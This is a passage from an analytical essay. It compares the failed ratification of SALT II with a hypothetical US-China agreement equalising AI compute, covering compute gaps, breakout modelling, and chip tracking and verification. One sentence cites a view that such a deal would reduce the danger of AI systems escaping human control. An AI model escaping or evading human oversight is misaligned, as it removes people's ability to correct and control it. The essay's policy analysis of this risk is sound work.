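| Gallup, informed respondents | March 1979 | 27% | 9% | 9% |
| Gallup, informed respondents | March 1980 | 26% | 26% | 9% |

In the first series, support fell by 22 points between April and July, before the brigade in Cuba became news. In the second series, support hardly fell, but opposition almost tripled. Gallup found the two sides about equal in September and again after the invasion of Afghanistan. The public therefore turned against the treaty while the Senate was debating it, and the invasion did not visibly change the balance.

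The opponents' campaign probably contributed to this, but people were also becoming more hawkish. In July 1978, more Americans thought the United States needed to be as strong as the Soviet Union than thought it needed to be stronger. By October 1979, 49 per cent wanted it to be stronger and 43 per cent wanted it to be equally strong. A treaty that set equal ceilings could not satisfy those who wanted to be stronger, however well it worked.

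In a Harris poll after the 1980 election, 64 per cent agreed with Ronald Reagan that the treaty "should be scrapped" and negotiations "started again". But the question exaggerated hostility to arms control, because it mentioned a popular new president and offered a replacement treaty. In the same poll, 83 per cent called it "vital" for the two countries to reach an agreement limiting nuclear arms.

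### December 1979

The administration could still bargain with a group of 19 senators, eight Democrats and 11 Republicans, who wrote to Carter about the treaty in December (Carter (1979), in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*). They included Nunn, Lloyd Bentsen of Texas, John Danforth of Missouri, Pete Domenici of New Mexico and John Warner of Virginia. The senators praised his five-year defence plan but raised doubts about the treaty's terms and the shift in the military balance. Carter replied on 17 December that he wanted to begin meetings with them soon and was confident of finding common ground. The State Department's official history describes the letter as a list of "serious concerns" that the administration set out to counter.

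The outcome in the Armed Services Committee was worse for Carter. Opponents had already leaked a hostile 31-page draft, written by staff, that had no official standing. The committee's summary of the year records closed meetings on the treaty on 18, 19 and 20 December, but gives no vote. By the usual account, ten of the 17 members endorsed a report that the treaty was not in the national interest as it stood, and the other seven abstained. The 10 to 0 result was less decisive than it sounds, because the abstainers had not taken a side and included people the administration still hoped to win over. But it was a bad sign that nobody on the Senate's main defence committee had voted to defend the treaty.

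Soviet troops moved into Afghanistan in the last week of December. On 3 January, the White House said the invasion had made consideration of the treaty "inappropriate at this time", although Carter still believed that ratification was in the country's interest. He asked Byrd only to delay the treaty, and it stayed on the Senate's calendar, though histories often say he withdrew it. Byrd agreed to the delay and repeated his support for the treaty, according to the Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty*.

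Democratic leaders had urged Carter to make the request, partly so that Republicans could not say they had forced him to give up the treaty. Baker still called the request a victory for the treaty's opponents. He said the administration, which had refused to link the treaty to Soviet conduct, had now "embraced linkage in a lavish way".

### Whether the treaty could have passed

Opponents of the treaty immediately said that the invasion had saved Carter from a defeat. *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway*, a New York Times report (Mohr, 1980), says Reagan called the invasion a convenient opportunity to avoid one. Gary Hart, a Democrat who supported the treaty, thought Carter had acted because the invasion would lead enough senators to reject it. Hart's explanation implies that the treaty could otherwise have passed.

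Rowny gave the lowest count, recalling in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that the treaty had about 55 votes and had been "dead in the water" for several months. He was an opponent remembering events years later, but neutral evidence also suggests the treaty might have failed. Mohr reported that informal polls of uncommitted senators, including one by his own newspaper, had shown a serious possibility of defeat even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan. But a Senate source told Guidry in October that the outcome was "too close to call", and Oyos uses the same words to describe the treaty's prospects when the Soviets invaded.

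These accounts can be reconciled. If Rowny was right about the 55 votes, and none of the 19 letter writers was among them, Carter needed 12 of the 19 to reach 67. That was a lot to ask, but these senators were the most interested in what he was offering, and they had just told him that they liked his defence plan. The treaty was probably short of 67 votes in mid-December, but its defeat was not yet certain.

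Platt describes two common explanations for why SALT II failed. Charles Kupperman of the Committee on the Present Danger argued that the Senate did not approve the treaty because it was badly flawed. Zbigniew Brzezinski blamed Soviet behaviour abroad, and liked to say that SALT lay "buried in the sands of Ogaden", the desert region where the Soviet Union had helped Ethiopia fight Somalia in 1977 and 1978. He thought the Senate would probably have approved the treaty if the negotiators had finished it eight to twelve months earlier.

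Platt put more weight on the administration's political mistakes, such as its handling of Baker and Glenn. He also thought the administration had encouraged senators to judge the treaty by Soviet conduct, because some officials had linked the two during the Ogaden war. His account explains how Carter lost votes he might have won, but he overrates good management when he suggests it might have saved the treaty nearly unchanged. Lloyd Cutler, the White House counsel, took over the campaign in June 1979 and, by Platt's own account, ran it much better, but support in the polls kept falling.

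Kupperman's explanation has the opposite weakness. Many senators did accept the critics' view of the strategic balance, and by December the opponents were strong enough to make ratification doubtful even without the invasion of Afghanistan. But several undecided senators wanted more American weapons rather than a different treaty, which suggests that they found SALT II's terms tolerable. The opponents had brought the treaty close to defeat, and the invasion then removed any chance that Carter could win the last dozen votes.

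### Why a dove pays more

Richard Nixon had won approval for SALT I in 1972 although it allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States. Jimmy Carter negotiated equal ceilings in SALT II but had to bargain for every vote. The difference was due partly to who was president and partly to the times, since détente was popular in 1972 and the Interim Agreement did not need a two-thirds majority.

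By the time he signed SALT II, Carter had cancelled the B-1 bomber, closed the Minuteman III production line, planned to withdraw troops from South Korea and decided not to deploy the neutron bomb. Platt thinks Carter, Brown and the Joint Chiefs lost much of their reputation for toughness because of these decisions, though he does not say the decisions were wrong. He also cites polls from 1977 and 1978 in which low confidence that the American negotiators would protect the country's interests was the strongest influence on opinion about SALT, ahead of beliefs about the military balance.

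Few senators could check the arithmetic of throw-weight and silo hardness, so they had to decide whom to trust. If a president known as a hawk says an agreement is safe, a doubtful senator has some reason to believe him, because he would have been willing to reject a bad one. A dove's assurance is less convincing, since people expect him to favour almost any agreement. He has to show in other ways that he takes the threat seriously, most obviously by backing new weapons. The political scientists Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz later called this extra burden the "ratification premium".

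Carter's promises on the MX and the defence budget fit this explanation well. They also fit the simpler explanation that the senators wanted the weapons and used the treaty to ask for them. A hawkish president might have faced the same demands, but he would probably have wanted the weapons anyway and so given up less. Platt advised later presidents that the tougher they seemed towards the Russians, the easier ratification would be.

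### Reagan and the unratified treaty

Reagan had called SALT II fatally flawed, but he did not discard it when he took office. At the end of 1982, Platt wrote that the administration had "adhered to the terms" of the treaty. In 1985 Reagan chose to dismantle an old missile submarine so that a new Trident would not put the United States over the limit on MIRVed missiles.

Hoehn's study suggests why the limits suited Reagan. In 1979 the Soviet Union had many new systems in production, while most American ones were still in development. Hoehn expected the Soviets to reach the ceilings with modern forces in about 1982, so the treaty would restrain them most between 1983 and 1985. The MX would not be ready until 1986. For most of Reagan's first term, the ceilings held back Soviet programmes more than American ones, as Carter's officials had told the Senate they would.

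Reagan announced in May 1986 that the United States would no longer be bound by the treaty's limits, and that November it exceeded one of them by deploying another bomber with cruise missiles. In October 1987 the Senate refused, by 55 votes to 44, to set aside a proposal by Dale Bumpers, an Arkansas Democrat, that would have forced Reagan to observe the treaty's key limits (Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes for Compliance With SALT II* (1987)). Those 55 votes were about as many as Rowny thought the treaty had in 1979, and still too few to ratify it.

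## Whether equal compute would be attacked as hidden inequality or as a surrendered lead

Opponents of SALT II objected to equal ceilings because they thought the Soviet Union was ahead, or soon would be, in the weapons that mattered. The United States would enter an equal-compute deal with China from the opposite position, with roughly six times as much compute as Chinese firms can use. American critics could therefore object to equality itself as giving up that lead, and would not need to find an inequality behind the equal numbers.

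Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. A training run is the long calculation that produces a new model. A deal could set the same compute limit for each training run, give both countries the same national total, or let China catch up over time.

### What a deal would make equal

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far surpasses humans. The draft agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. This ceiling is low, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring.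 The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms and ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s outside monitored facilities.

These limits are the same for every country, but they apply to individual runs, not national totals. A country with six times as much compute could do six times as many permitted runs, or run many more copies of its existing models. Even so, Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American technological lead. This is probably because the lead depends on ever larger runs and better algorithms, and the agreement would stop both.

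In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a partial path towards equality in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, sets out its main terms. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate about 98.5 per cent of existing ones, and move them to data centres that the other side could audit. They would raise a common ceiling on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most capable humans.

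Plan A would equalise permitted capability, not compute. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought, says that the United States would have 80 per cent of the world's compute before the deal and China 8 per cent. In 2040 the shares would be 35 and 20 per cent. The United States would still lead China, but by less than two to one instead of ten to one.

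The world's total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. On those figures, American compute would reach more than 4,000 times its level before the deal and Chinese compute about 25,000 times, so the United States would lose much of its relative lead despite its own growth.

Neither Plan A nor the draft agreement requires equal national totals. A deal that did would have to say whether "equal" meant the same ceiling or the same actual amount. If the ceiling was today's American total, the United States would have to stop expanding while China could grow sixfold. Even if China doubled its compute every year, it would need more than two and a half years to catch up. Chinese critics could then adapt Paul Nitze's complaint about the limit of 820 MIRVed ICBMs, which only the Soviet Union could reach before the treaty expired. If the ceiling was today's Chinese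 total, the United States would have to switch off about five-sixths of its compute.

### The starting gap

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. The research firm modelled two American policies. Under a transactional policy, the Trump administration would let Chinese firms rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the administration and Congress would act against chip smuggling and remote access, and withdraw export licences for Nvidia's H200 chip.

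The table gives American compute as a multiple of Chinese compute.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China expands chip production successfully | 2030, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 5 | 17 |

Rhodium Group expects something between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influences in the White House will keep the government from committing fully to either.

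Other estimates of the starting gap are similar. The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* puts the American share of the world's AI computing power in mid-2025 at 74 per cent and the Chinese share at 14 per cent, a ratio of about five to one.

The forecasts for 2030 vary much more, and they matter more for judging a deal. A critic could compare equal totals with a forecast lead of seventeen to one, and a supporter with one of three to one. Senators had a similar problem in 1979, when George Seignious and John Lehman disagreed about how many missiles the Soviets would build without a treaty. The range for compute is much wider, and a good part of it depends on how much Chinese factories produce, which the United States can only partly limit.

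The estimates also depend on which country each chip is assigned to. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American AI company Anthropic, cites a press report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their best models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asia. Rhodium Group reports that a recent Commerce Department rule closed the loophole that let Chinese developers rent such chips abroad. Negotiators would still have to decide whether to count a chip towards the country where it is located, its owner's country or its user's country. The SALT negotiators argued for years over a comparable question, whether to count American nuclear forces stationed in Europe.

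The size of the gap is the main difference from 1979. SALT II codified a rough equality that already existed, since the Soviet Union had only about 10 per cent more launchers and bombers than the United States. If the United States and China split their present compute evenly, the United States would lose about 42 per cent of its compute and China would have three and a half times what it has now.

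For this reason, the charge of a surrendered lead would be stronger against equal compute totals than it was against SALT II. An equal-compute deal would easily pass the test in Henry Jackson's 1972 amendment, but American hawks would probably still oppose it.

### What a chip count would miss

The argument about heavy missiles would partly apply to an equal-compute deal. SALT II counted a silo as one launcher regardless of its missile's throw-weight, and a treaty that only counted chips would count a slow chip the same as a fast one. The parallel is an inference, but it suggests that each country's critics would look for a hidden inequality in chip speed.

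A plain chip count would favour the United States, because American companies design better chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that a large system from Huawei, China's leading chip company, needs about twice as much silicon wafer and memory as Nvidia's best server for the same performance. Negotiators could remove most of this advantage by measuring computing power in H100-equivalents, as Scher and colleagues do, instead of counting chips. The SALT negotiators had no such easy remedy, because satellites could not see inside a silo.

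Even then, counting only arithmetic speed would leave out memory, which limits how quickly a chip can get the data it works on. Anthropic reports that China cannot yet make the most advanced memory in large quantities, so leaving memory out would also favour the United States.

Algorithms are harder to count than chips, and a better algorithm gets more capability from the same chips. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States probably has better algorithms, but only slightly, because companies and governments constantly learn or steal each other's methods. Chinese critics could say that equal compute hid this American advantage. Plan A would remove the advantage by making companies publish their algorithms. Without such a rule, it might still shrink, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and China would have much more compute for experiments than it has now.

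Equal compute would also make research talent more important. The AI Futures Project says China may have two to four times as much talent as the United States, though it is not sure China will have any advantage. It argues that such an advantage would hardly matter next to the American lead in compute. In its model, a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best humans, would make progress only 25 times as fast. If the same relationship holds on a smaller scale, two to four times the talent would make progress about 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. That is a modest gain compared with a fivefold lead in compute, but it would be significant if compute were equal.

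China has an advantage in electricity, having generated more than twice as much as the United States in 2024, according to the Atlantic Council. The Carnegie Endowment warns that limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are increasingly constraining American data centres. If a deal held American compute at or below its present total, the United States would already have enough power for its chips. But if compute grew ten-thousandfold, as it would under Plan A, which country filled its allowance could depend on how quickly each could build power stations.

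China might also get more military and industrial value from the same AI. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, lists batteries, industrial robots, mid-range drones and power plants among the many goods in which China leads. Two countries with identical AI systems could therefore produce very different amounts of equipment. For an American critic, this advantage would be the closest counterpart to the SS-18, because counting compute more accurately would not remove it. But the advantage is in manufacturing, and China would have it with or without a deal.

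### A worked example of equal totals and unequal projects

A national total also leaves out how a country divides its compute. The most capable model usually comes from the project with the most compute, so a country that puts most of its chips into one project can build a better model than a rival that has more chips but spreads them among many companies.

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 per cent. In its scenario, China gathers chips equal to 10 per cent of the world total into a single national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 per cent of the world total. The Chinese project therefore has two-thirds of China's compute, while the American company has between a fifth and just over a quarter of America's.

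The table applies those proportions to an equal division of the two countries' chips and to Plan A's shares for 2040. All figures are percentages of the world's compute.

| Case | US total | Leading US project | Chinese total | Leading Chinese project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's scenario | 75 | 15–20 | 15 | 10 |
| Equal totals | 45 | 9–12 | 45 | 30 |
| Plan A's shares in 2040 | 35 | 7–9 | 20 | 13 |

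In the original scenario, the leading American project is 1.5 to 2 times as large as the leading Chinese one. If the two countries had equal total compute, the Chinese project would be about 2.5 to 3.3 times as large as the American one. The Chinese project would still be larger under Plan A's shares, even though the United States would have more compute overall. An American critic could therefore attack equal totals on both grounds, arguing that the United States had given up its lead for an equality that left China's leading project larger than its own.

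The example depends on an assumption about Chinese policy, not a measurement. American compute could also become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that much of the world's AI compute lies outside the leading AI companies today, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding faster than the industry. The American government could also pool the country's compute. Epoch AI estimates that this would bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year. If the leading American project also had two-thirds of its country's compute, equal national totals would give the two leading projects equal compute. That would require a degree of central control in the United States that many opponents of a deal would dislike just as much.

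If each country divides its compute as in the example, the United States needs about two and a half to three and a third times China's total for its leading project to keep up with China's. Rhodium Group's lowest forecast for 2030 is that the United States will have three times China's total. The United States could therefore lose its advantage in the leading project even without a deal.

A ceiling on each training run would remove much of the problem, because a larger project could not use its extra compute to train a larger model, though it could still run more experiments and more copies of finished models. SALT II addressed a similar problem by setting narrower ceilings within its overall limit, and a compute treaty could cap any one project's share of the national total.

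### Keeping the lead or sharing it

Critics have already accused Plan A of surrendering a lead. Forethought objects that the plan would bring China nearly level in compute and fully level in algorithms, leaving it much better placed to win a race if the deal collapsed. The charge of hidden inequality is harder to find. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists ten common criticisms of the plan in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, including that the plan misunderstands the race with China, but none concerns how to count compute. This is unsurprising, since Plan A does not promise equal totals.

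In May 2026, Anthropic made the fullest case for keeping the lead. It argued that the Chinese Communist Party could use advanced AI to automate repression and strengthen its army, and that democracies should set the rules for the technology. It also argued that a close race would push companies and governments on both sides to neglect safety. It estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, and thought the United States and its allies could extend this lead to one to two years by stopping chip smuggling, remote access and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

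Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the controls it recommends, but that does not make its argument wrong. A more serious difficulty is that a large American lead in compute has so far produced only a small lead in models. Anthropic attributes this to the loopholes it wants to close. If Anthropic is right, the United States would give up more by accepting equal compute than the current gap between models suggests.

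The value of a lead also depends on whether AI that builds its own successors without human help will give the leading country a decisive advantage or only a gradual one, which Rhodium Group identifies as the central question. Robert Jervis could dismiss nuclear superiority because a country that was behind could still destroy its rival's cities. A country that came second in AI might have no comparable protection apart from its existing nuclear weapons. The charge of a surrendered lead could therefore have more substance than Nitze's charge of Soviet superiority had. But the possibility of a decisive advantage also gives China a strong reason to refuse a deal that keeps it behind.

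In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), a Lawfare article, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development that would leave it "permanently in second place". They want the United States to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), also by Goldstein and Salib, proposed that both governments back a single laboratory, which would avoid the problem of two unequal national projects.

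They and Anthropic both support talks with China on AI safety, and both want the United States to bargain from strength. Anthropic thinks the talks will go best while the United States has a large lead. They differ over whether the United States should be prepared to give up that lead as part of the bargain.

There is little direct evidence of what China would accept. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects China to agree partly because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would favour it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* replies that a confident country about eight months behind may see no need for such an intrusive agreement. An opinion column, Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), offers one small sign of suspicion. When its author mentioned American and Soviet cooperation on nuclear weapons to a counterpart in Beijing, the counterpart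 replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

American behaviour in the 1970s partly supports Goldstein and Salib. Under SALT I, the United States accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union, but only for five years and while it led in bombers and warheads. The Senate soon asked that no later treaty repeat the arrangement. By analogy, China might temporarily accept less compute in exchange for something else, such as access to American algorithms, but it would probably resist a permanent arrangement.

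The analogy counts against protecting the American lead by freezing the construction of new chip factories and data centres. Forethought suggests that a deal should at first impose such a freeze and let AI improve slowly through better software, mainly because a large stock of chips would make any later race faster and more dangerous. But a freeze would also preserve something like the present six-to-one ratio, and China would have as much reason to object as Jackson had in 1972.

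Plan A offers China more, at a greater risk to the United States. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Plan A itself puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. Each country could keep some chips in storage in the pre-deal proportions, so if the two countries destroyed each other's working data centres after a breach, the American advantage in compute would return to ten to one. China would still keep the algorithms, and probably the chip technology, that it had gained under the deal.

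Forethought nevertheless thinks Plan A would reduce the danger of AI systems escaping human control by much more than it would increase the chance of Chinese dominance. A senator who thought that danger was small would have little reason to accept a greater chance of Chinese dominance to reduce it.

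## Breakout, cheating and false security in a compute deal

The remaining charges against SALT II were that, while the treaty was in force, the Soviet Union could prepare a disarming strike, exploit the threat of one, or cheat while Americans relaxed. A compute deal raises similar fears. The closest counterpart to the window of vulnerability is a breakout, in which one country secretly resumes AI development while the other keeps to an agreed pause.

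### The time left to respond

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models such a breakout in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Gan calculates how long a paused country would have to respond before its rival overtook it, and calls this time the response window. A longer response window makes an agreement safer, unlike the window of vulnerability, which would have made the United States less safe the longer it lasted.

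The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their AI, and then the follower secretly starts again. It advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so diffusion slows as the gap narrows. At the baseline, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. The response window is this catch-up time minus any delay before the leader can restart its programme.

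Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months during the pause. After one year of honest compliance, a follower that broke out would catch up in 8.6 months; after two years, it would take 5.7 months. A comparison of the two countries' best models would show no change, but the leader would have half as much time to respond.

The agreement lasts only while both countries will pay for enough monitoring to deter a breakout. For illustration, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond in time, and 1.0 if they race openly. A breakout that inspectors catch in time leads to the open race. If p is the chance that they catch it, a country has nothing to gain from breaking out when

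p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 = 2.5

which makes p about 32 per cent. That is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan does, but one that tried anyway would succeed about two times in three.

The shorter the response window, the more monitoring it takes to reach 32 per cent. At Gan's baseline cost, the countries would not pay for enough monitoring once the window fell below 6.9 months, which happens just before month 19. Halving the cost would extend the agreement to nearly month 32, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. A two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme would bring the agreement's end forward to about month 11.

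### What equal compute does to the window

A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. At the baseline cost of monitoring, no agreement between the two could start.

That comparison exaggerates what an equal-compute deal would change, because Gan's baseline follower is much weaker than China. The follower gets most of its progress from diffusion, and its own research moves at the speed that 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. China has about a sixth of American compute. The table shows Gan's other cases and converts research speeds into compute using the model's rule that speed grows with the square root of compute.

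| Follower's compute as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (baseline) | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| about 7% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| about 18% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 50% | 6.0 months | never starts |
| 100% | 4.4 months | never starts |

China's present position is closest to the third row. On these figures, equal compute would shorten the American response window from about 7.6 months to 4.4, and an agreement would be fragile even without equal compute.

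If monitoring cost half the baseline amount, countries with equal compute could begin a deal, because a window of about 3.4 months would be long enough. But Gan's formula implies that the deal would last only about five months, or about 18 months if monitoring cost a quarter of the baseline.

These agreements run out because compute keeps growing, and a deal could stop that growth. If both countries held their national totals constant, the catch-up time would be about 5.1 months by the same formula and would not shrink as the pause went on. At half the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement could then last for the whole pause. A limit on each training run would not have this effect, because both countries could keep adding chips.

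If the two countries had equally capable AI as well as equal compute, there would be no gap to close, and whichever broke out would be ahead at once. Gan therefore asks how big a lead would decide the contest. If six months of full-speed progress were enough, no agreement could start at the baseline cost. If it took 12 months of progress, an agreement could last until about month 12, and if it took 18, until about month 23. In the model, then, whether equals can make a deal depends on how soon a lead becomes decisive, which nobody knows.

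Gan assumes that being overtaken is decisive for unequal countries, which is doubtful in the baseline case. Even if the leader stayed paused for the full three years while the follower passed it, the leader would still be the first to build AI better than the top human experts, because its research would be so much faster than the follower's once it restarted. A follower with equal compute would not have this disadvantage in research speed, so American critics could fairly say that equal compute would remove a margin of safety.

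Gan calls the calibration illustrative. The timings come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the value assigned to controlling AI isn't based on evidence. The forecasts of 1979 had a similar weakness, since the formula for destroying silos was sound but the figures for Soviet accuracy were wrong. Gan's conclusion that equality shortens the window is much more reliable than any of the dates. The model is a version of the charge against SALT II, but Gan offers it as a guide to making agreements last, not as a case against them.

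### Whether AI has a counterpart to the submarine

Nitze's coercion scenario was weak mainly because American submarines would have survived a Soviet strike. A country that fell behind in AI would need a similar deterrent that its rival could not destroy.

Nuclear-armed submarines might be the simplest protection against a rival that cheats or breaks out of a compute deal. A country with worse AI could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, so its rival could not threaten its survival without risking its own.

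AI models are also easy to copy and hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calculates that a cluster equivalent to 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and looks from outside like any building with ordinary air conditioning. An attacker could destroy the largest data centres, which are as fixed and visible as missile silos, but could hardly be sure of finding every small cluster.

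But a hidden copy of a second-rate model would not threaten anything as bad as the destruction of a city. Submarines were useful to the weaker side because a warhead does the same damage whether or not the enemy has more warheads. AI may be different. Dodge and Hochberg, two American opponents of AI arms control, write that "the best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one". They point to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. A hostile country with such a model could attack before its rival fixed the flaws. Better AI might also help find submarines or disrupt the systems that command them, though nobody has shown that it can.

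For now, nuclear deterrence seems strong enough to rule out the worst kind of coercion. It offers less protection against smaller demands, because a threat of nuclear retaliation over them would be hard to believe. Nitze had the same worry about the Middle East and Africa.

Gan's model includes something close to Nitze's premise that a president would give in because responding would be worse. By the AI Futures Project's own risk estimates, an open race begun at the start of the pause would carry an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. A leader who believed this would rather stay paused than restart, even after catching the other country cheating, so threatening to restart would not deter the other country. The threat becomes believable only after about six months, once safety research during the pause has made a race less dangerous.

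Robert Jervis's answer to a strike on the silos was to do nothing for the moment. That would not work against an AI breakout, because the country that waited would fall further behind every day. The coercion charge is therefore stronger in principle for AI than it was for missiles, but it still depends on the claim that a lead of a few months would give one country decisive power. The charge's proponents assert this, and Gan assumes it.

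### The charge that China would cheat

The fullest recent version of the cheating charge came from the National Institute for Public Policy, which still defends Team B's warning about mirror-imaging. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down, and because it intends to cheat. They expect that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not have to.

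They compare this with German behaviour under the Treaty of Versailles and with Soviet nuclear arms control, and say the Soviets had an "extremely poor track record of compliance". They support that claim with a 2025 State Department report, which they cite for Russian violations. They never mention SALT II.

The Soviet Union's record of complying with arms agreements was mixed. It ran a large secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention that banned such weapons, and in 1989 it admitted that a radar at Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty. But even Moynihan found no conclusive proof of a major violation of SALT I, and the Soviet Union broadly kept to the numerical limits of SALT II for years. Its worst violation was of the biological weapons convention, which had no inspections, and it complied better with the limits that satellites could check. This record is a reason to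 doubt an AI agreement that nobody can verify, but it does not show that every agreement would fail.

Dodge and Hochberg also say that arms control treaties limited what the United States could learn about the weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee had found the opposite for SALT II.

China has also not behaved quite as they describe. When the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, Beijing had a good opportunity to slow its rival down. According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Beijing rejected the idea, and its foreign ministry called the warnings "fearmongering". Singer thinks this position could change if Chinese companies see more evidence of danger in their own models.

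Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, software and cloud access, and to develop AI as fast as possible to keep "escalation dominance", the ability to prevail at every level of a conflict. This policy depends on knowing where chips go, which is in some tension with their claim that computing time cannot be subject to inspections or ceilings. They could answer that export controls are useful even if a tenth of the chips leak, whereas a treaty might fail if a tenth went missing, though that would depend on what the treaty limits.

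### What inspectors could check

Verification depends on following new chips from the factory, finding chips a country has hidden, and checking what the declared chips are doing.

New chips are the easiest to track. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced manufacturing machines. American officials had no such suppliers to monitor in 1979, when the Soviet Union built its missiles in its own closed factories. This advantage will shrink as China makes more of its own chips, and inspectors would then need access to Chinese factories.

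Chips that already exist are harder to account for. The researchers report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators to trace much of the remainder, but around a million could still be left untraced. Analysts can usually recognise a data centre with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents in satellite images by its cooling equipment, though this figure comes from a single analysis. The researchers could not rule out that a government actively hiding a site could conceal one with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

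How much such a site matters depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above ceilings from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The table shows how long hidden sites would need to reach three of these ceilings, assuming each H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 40 per cent of its peak speed.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
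|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9 to 10 months |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 4 weeks |

The lowest ceiling is in the draft by Scher and colleagues. A hidden site of 10,000 chips could exceed it in about three days, so even a little cheating would matter. Small violations would matter much less under a limit on national totals. If each country had about nine million chips, 100,000 hidden ones would add roughly 1 per cent, and Moynihan's argument about modest cheating on warheads would apply. Those hidden chips would still be dangerous if developers found ways to train powerful models with much less compute.

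The third task is to check that declared chips do only what their owners say. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that each data centre keep a register of what its chips did. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the work in a secure facility that both countries trusted. If the register was accurate, the inspectors could show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden training run. Another method is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group could then still answer users' questions but could not exchange enough data with other groups to train a large model.

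Engineers are testing ways to do this without seeing a company's secrets. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses the electric current a chip draws, with recordings from an Nvidia H200 that include training hidden among ordinary use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power readings alone are not enough, because other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, can look the same. A determined government could also disguise forbidden work as permitted work, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) compares to users tricking a model's safety filters.

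Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible, even soon, if governments have the political will, but they admit that most of the methods need years of research first. Until then, inspectors with physical access to data centres could do much of the verification. Scher helped to write the draft agreement, so he has a reason to be hopeful, but the need for inspectors would make a deal harder to reach. SALT II did without inspectors, but a compute deal could not, so both governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most valuable buildings.

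Dodge and Hochberg therefore go too far when they call meaningful verification "almost impossible". They have a better case against limits on how people use AI, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email. But the 1979 critics' case about verification would be stronger in 2026, because a training run gives off no signal comparable to a missile's flight tests. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the hardest part of a deal between them.

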